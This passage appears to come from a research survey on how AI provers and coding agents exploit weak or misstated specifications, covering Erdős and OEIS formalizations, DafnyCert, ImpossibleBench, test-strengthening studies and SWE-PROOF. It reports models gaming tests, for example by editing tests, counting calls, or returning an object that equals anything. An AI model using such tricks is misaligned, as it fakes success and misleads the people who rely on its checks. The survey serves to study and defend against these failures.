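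The choice of reading can reverse the answer. For the second of these problems, number 741, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that the claim in part (i) is false for exact density, true for upper density and still open for lower density. Problem 728 was also vague. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an AI system first proved one reading, but it was unclear at the time whether Erdős had meant that one. The same account now treats the problem as fully resolved by AI.

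AlphaProof Nexus settled another of Green's problems for real-valued functions, but Green explained that the challenge was about complex-valued ones. The agent couldn't immediately solve that version. A separate numerical search suggested a counterexample, and the agent then proved that it worked. The intended solution was therefore within reach, and in terms of the model, the exploit came first because i was lower.

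An easy argument for a misstated theorem doesn't always give a prover an easy proof. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, dropped Vaught's conjecture, which concerns how many countable models a logical theory can have. The available Lean version followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. But Lean's standard axioms can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, so a prover limited to those axioms can't use that argument. The statement was still a poor test, because assuming the hypothesis makes it trivial.

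Results on conjectures about integer sequences look better. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model translate 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. Before attempting each conjecture, their agent had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence gave the right first few terms. They report 44 proofs of conjectures that people reviewed and found to be correctly stated. It isn't clear from this wording whether the review rejected any others, but Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, understands the review to have found no faulty statements. These conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations, so there is less to get wrong in translating them than in translating most research mathematics.

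Adamczewski ran general-purpose language models on the same 492 statements without checking them again. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. A second proof checker did not confirm five of its solutions, because the formal statements of those conjectures had an unusual defect. Adamczewski thinks at least some other statements are probably faulty too, and that these are probably easier to settle than correct ones.

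If so, the faulty statements should be concentrated among the cheapest solutions. Across the models Adamczewski tested, the proportion of conjectures settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. The results include the cost of each solution, so reviewers could check whether faulty statements are more common among the cheapest solutions than among the most expensive. If they are not, that would count against the idea that misstated theorems are solved first because they are easy.

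## Changing the specification while the search stays the same

Most of the comparisons so far kept the specification fixed and varied the search. The reverse test keeps the generator and the number of attempts the same and changes only what the verifier accepts. If the ratio of exploits to intended solutions determines what a search returns, the share of exploits should change with the specification, by an amount one can calculate from candidates the search has already produced. If only search strength mattered, a capable search would presumably exploit a tight specification about as often as a loose one.

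### Specifications that allow only one output

At one extreme, a specification leaves no room for exploits. Silva and colleagues built a tool, DafnyCert, to find out which specifications come close to this. It certifies each specification as strong (only one output is allowed for each valid input) or weak.

DafnyCert supports each verdict with evidence that anyone can recheck. For a weak specification, the evidence is a second implementation that passes verification, along with an input for which its output differs from the original's. For a strong one, it is a proof that two calls to the method with the same input must return the same result. Dafny verifies calls using only the method's specification, not its code, so this proof shows that the specification allows only one output for each input.

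All programs that meet a strong specification compute the same function. If the author cares only about outputs, these programs are either all intended or all exploits, so the share of exploits is 0% or 100% from the first accepted program onwards. A stronger search may find an accepted program sooner, but it can't change the share.

A strong specification allows only one behaviour, but that behaviour may not be the one in the task description. In one benchmark, DafnyCert certified such a specification as strong, though human annotators had labelled it weak. Every program that met it was an exploit. Such cases may be uncommon. Silva and colleagues also checked ten specifications from another benchmark that had been labelled weak but that DafnyCert had certified as strong, and all ten matched their task descriptions.

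A weak specification, such as a request for any route between two towns, may have no exploits. Proof that a specification is weak therefore shows that it is flawed only when the task has a single right answer.

Of the 3,910 methods that Silva and colleagues examined, 587 had strong specifications and 3,323 had weak ones. This proportion isn't representative, because most of the methods came from a benchmark whose creators had asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification per problem. But the model often failed to write a strong one, and among the files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak.

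Many of the weak specifications accepted programs that did no work. In a sample of 431 weak specifications, Silva and colleagues could prove 68.7% weak just by replacing the method's whole body with default outputs. When a task has one right answer, such a program is an exploit, and almost any search would find it early.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

At the other extreme, the satisfying set contains no intended solutions. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created this situation by changing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any program that passed the tests was an exploit.

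ImpossibleBench changes the tests in two ways. A "one-off" mutation alters the expected result of a single test, so that a function that should return 4 for the input 2 must now return 5. A function can still pass by treating that input as a special case. A "conflicting" mutation keeps the original test and adds the altered one beside it, so the function must return both 4 and 5 for the same input. No ordinary function can do this, so an agent has to edit the tests, count calls so that the function can answer differently the second time, or return an object that compares equal to anything. GPT-5 used the last method on one task, with a class that compared equal to any string.

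Zhong and colleagues applied both mutations to 349 real software issues from SWE-bench and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. They tested GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, three Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The 2.9% is three tasks, and they may not all be exploits, because LiveCodeBench has no reference solutions to confirm that each mutation contradicted its task.

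The prompt greatly affected how often models passed. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The same change lowered o3's pass rate from above 85% to 33%.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12% when they could end the attempt by flagging the task for a human. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The ratio was infinite throughout, so every pass used an unintended solution, but how often an agent passed depended on whether it was willing to give up. An agent that refuses or fails an impossible task has done what the author would want, but the ratio doesn't reflect this because it covers only accepted solutions.

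Zhong and colleagues also found that models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks, whereas in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* harder games led to more cheating. The arrival-rate model may explain the difference, since the rate of intended solutions on an impossible task is already zero and difficulty can only slow down the exploits. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated codebase even to cheat in it.

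### The same search with stronger tests

Most specifications lie between these extremes. In Long and Rinard's program-repair study, SPR found about 12 exploits per correct patch on php, which has 8,471 tests, and about 319 per correct patch on the other programs, which have between 12 and 773 tests each. But php differs from the other programs in more than its tests, so we can't conclude that the tests caused the difference in these ratios.

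Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a controlled version of this comparison by training two copies of a small language model on the same 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, with the same random seeds and amount of computation. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a different set of about a hundred tests per task. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the model and recorded how often they passed the original tests but failed the larger set.

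These early samples predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs. The rank correlation was 0.80, or 0.79 after Zhang controlled for difficulty. Wrong programs were rewarded at close to their long-run rate from the first training steps, and the rate did not grow even when training was extended from 400 steps to 800. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong answers. This is good evidence for the ratio view, because weights measured before the search, combined with the specification, predicted where the exploits would appear.

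It is less clear how far the result extends, since the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short. In the rubric experiments, the rate of exploitation did rise during training under the weak judge. Zhang also counted a program as wrong if it failed the larger set of tests, but a closer audit could confirm errors in only about 48% of the rewarded programs counted as wrong.

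Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, provide a more direct test of whether one can calculate the effect of a new specification from old samples. They examined 1,854 different test-passing patches that a 9-billion-parameter model had written for real software issues. They counted a patch as wrong only if two other language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that worked both before and after the developers' own fix. By this cautious rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong.

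The researchers then wrote 493 new tests for 143 of the tasks, which caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. When they trained the model with these tests, its reward on those tasks was 13 points lower than in training without them. Applying the new tests to patches from the run without them lowered the reward by about as much. Rescoring the old patches therefore predicted the new specification's effect on reward. The tests removed exploits from the accepted patches, but there was no clear sign that training with them changed what the model wrote.

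In both experiments, stricter tests made little difference to the trained model's score on new tasks, with a gain of 0.20 percentage points in the first. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a larger effect. It compared two training runs on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with strengthened tests. The model scored 59.1 after 200 steps with the strengthened tests, but at most 55.5 in 350 steps with the original ones. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a sudden drop in test accuracy partway through training after its researchers mixed in weakly tested problems, although this changed the problems as well as the tests.

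These results may be compatible. *Arctic-SWE* selected test suites that were too loose and strengthened them, while the 493 new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches. According to Zhang and colleagues, the *Arctic-SWE* results also come from single runs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

The calculation from old samples stops working when an agent reads the new tests and changes its approach. That probably explains why extra visible tests widened the gap on the C compiler task in *SpecBench*, which attributes the result to the conflicting demands that the larger set placed on tightly connected code. With a fixed generator, adding a test that rejects only exploits cannot raise the share of exploits.

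### Formal specifications for real software issues

Tests check a limited number of inputs, while a proof can cover every input a specification allows. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of real problems from Python projects. They used three verification systems, including Lean, and tested Claude Opus 4.8.

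Given only the description of each issue, the model wrote patches that passed the hidden tests for 425 of the 500 issues. For each of these, an auditor, also a language model, tried to write new tests that the model's patch would fail and the developers' patch would pass. It succeeded for 134 of the 425, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues report 26.8% because they divide by all 500 issues.

This comparison kept the patches the same and changed only the condition for accepting them. But the audit may overstate the number of exploits because it uses the developers' patch as the standard. If an issue leaves some choice open, a patch can differ from the developers' and still do what the issue's author wanted.

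Ma and colleagues also ran the model with different kinds of specification.

| Specification the model worked from | Passed the hidden tests | Passed under a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 58.2% (audit) |
| Structured prose, supplied | 97.8% | 80.0% (audit) |
| Formal, supplied | 95.1% | 94.2% (proof) |
| Formal, written by the model | 84.8% | 84.7% (proof) |

The formal rows are averages over the three systems. For patches with a proof, the stricter check also required a panel of language models to agree that the patch did the same thing as the program the model had proved correct.

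When the model was given a formal specification, nearly all the patches that passed the tests also passed the stricter check, and the gap between the two pass rates shrank from 26.8 points to 0.9. With structured prose instead, the gap was 17.8 points. But the two checks are different, and the model could read the specification in both cases, so the search had changed too. The pass rate on the hidden tests rose by about ten points even though those tests stayed the same. Part of this rise came from learning which functions to edit, since that information alone raised the rate from 85.0% to 88.2%.

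The last row shows that a proof can mean little when the model writes its own specification. The proof requirement removed almost nothing, and the model solved no more issues than it had without a specification. In a separate experiment, only about 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of the failures left out some of the functions the issue affected, so a program could do anything in those functions. A model that overlooks part of a task when it writes the program will probably overlook the same part when it writes the specification.

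### Rewarding specifications for what they reject

Researchers can also train a model to write stricter specifications. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a working program, run it on some inputs, and replace the outputs with wrong ones. A good specification should reject these altered input-output pairs.

Their example is a method that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, they replace the correct answer, 5, with 14, 100 and 3, and for the empty array they replace −1 with 99. One specification covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects only the 3, one of the four wrong outputs, so its score is 0.25. A second specification also covers empty arrays, and it adds the requirement that the result for a non-empty array be one of its elements. It rejects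 14, 100 and 3, so its score is 0.75. In training, this score determines up to half of the reward, but it counts only if Dafny can verify the original program against the specification.

The gains after this training were modest. With eight attempts per program, the share of altered outputs that the largest model's specifications rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. The share of programs that Dafny could verify rose from 11.2% to 16.8%. The paper's headline figures of 26% and 50% are these gains expressed as relative increases.

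The requirement that the program verify was essential. When Huang and colleagues removed it from the reward for a smaller model, the specifications rejected more altered outputs (29.4% instead of 22.2%), but Dafny verified fewer programs than before training. This is unsurprising, because a specification that rejects every output would get a perfect score for rejection.

The method also treats the program's own behaviour as correct. If the program is an exploit, the best-scoring specification will describe the exploit exactly and may reject what the author wanted. SpecRL can therefore help someone who already has an intended solution describe it precisely, but it can't be used to check whether a solution is the intended one.

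### How quickly checks remove exploits

Suppose a satisfying set contains |U| exploits and the author adds m checks. Each check catches a given exploit with probability at least ε, independently of the other checks. The exploit then survives all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding this up over all the exploits gives

expected number of surviving exploits ≤ |U| × (1 − ε)^m.

The exploits don't have to be independent, because expected values add even when they are dependent. Blumer and colleagues' argument for short rules uses the same mathematics, with bad rules in place of exploits. One can also replace |U| with the total weight w(U). If the checks accept every intended solution, the ratio then falls, on average, to at most (1 − ε)^m times its original value.

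With a million exploits and ε = 0.05, about 270 checks reduce the expected number of survivors to one. Being 99% sure that none survives takes about 360. Making the set of exploits ten times larger adds only about 45 checks, whatever the set's original size. So even if the number of exploits grows very quickly as the search space widens, the number of checks needed to remove them grows much more slowly, as long as ε stays the same.

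In the pair-of-bits example, a check could be a random input paired with its correctly sorted output. Each of the 80 exploits is wrong on at least one of the four inputs, so ε is 1/4, and the formula guarantees fewer than one expected survivor after 16 checks. Only 8 are needed, because most of the exploits are wrong on several inputs and fail sooner. Random checks remove the worst programs first and leave those closest to a correct sort, so about 90% of the exploits expected to survive 8 checks are wrong on only one input. If the author chose the checks deliberately, four would be enough, one for each input.

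### Exploits that no check reaches

The formula fails for exploits that the checks can't catch, because ε is zero for them. If 1,000 of the million exploits are of this kind, about 1,001 exploits will survive 270 checks, and 1,000 will survive 2,700.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) gives two reasons why the tests for a software issue may miss a wrong patch. They may never run the code that the patch changed, or they may run it but check only superficial features of the result. Adding more tests of the same kind fixes neither problem. *SWE-ABS* therefore first looks for changed code that the tests don't run. It then generates plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests and writes new tests to reject them. This can remove exploits much faster than random checks, but only exploits that resemble a wrong patch a person or model has produced.

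Checks also help less than the formula suggests when they share the same gaps. If a model misreads the task, a hundred tests it writes may catch little more than one would. IronFleet's specification permitted duplicate requests, and adding clauses about other matters would not have changed that.

### Checks that reject intended solutions

A new check can also exclude solutions that the author wanted. Suppose each check wrongly rejects a given intended solution with probability 0.01, again independently. After 270 checks with ε = 0.05, the expected weight of exploits has fallen by a factor of about a million, but only 6.6% of the expected intended weight remains. If there was only one intended solution, the checks have probably rejected it, even though the ratio has improved greatly.

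*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports this kind of trade-off. On one programming problem, added tests reduced false positives from 20.28% to 3.00%, but they also reduced the share of supposedly correct solutions that passed from 100% to 80.52%. If both figures are acceptance rates, the ratio fell by a factor of about 5.4, compared with about 6.8 for false positives alone.

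Such losses are hard to interpret without reading the programs. On another problem, the added tests rejected 7.33% of the solutions labelled correct, and manual inspection found real bugs in the rejected ones. Elsewhere, the new tests were at fault, because some used inputs that the problem statement ruled out and others were so slow to process that most correct programs ran out of time.

Ordinary test suites can have the same fault before anyone tightens them. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had at least one test that rejected correct fixes, for example because it called a private function that the issue never mentioned. In their training set, 74% of the tasks their model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved, so some of the unsolved tasks were in effect accidental versions of those in ImpossibleBench.

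They repaired some of these tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and changed the tests for only one of them. The untrained model then succeeded an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts at each repaired task, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.
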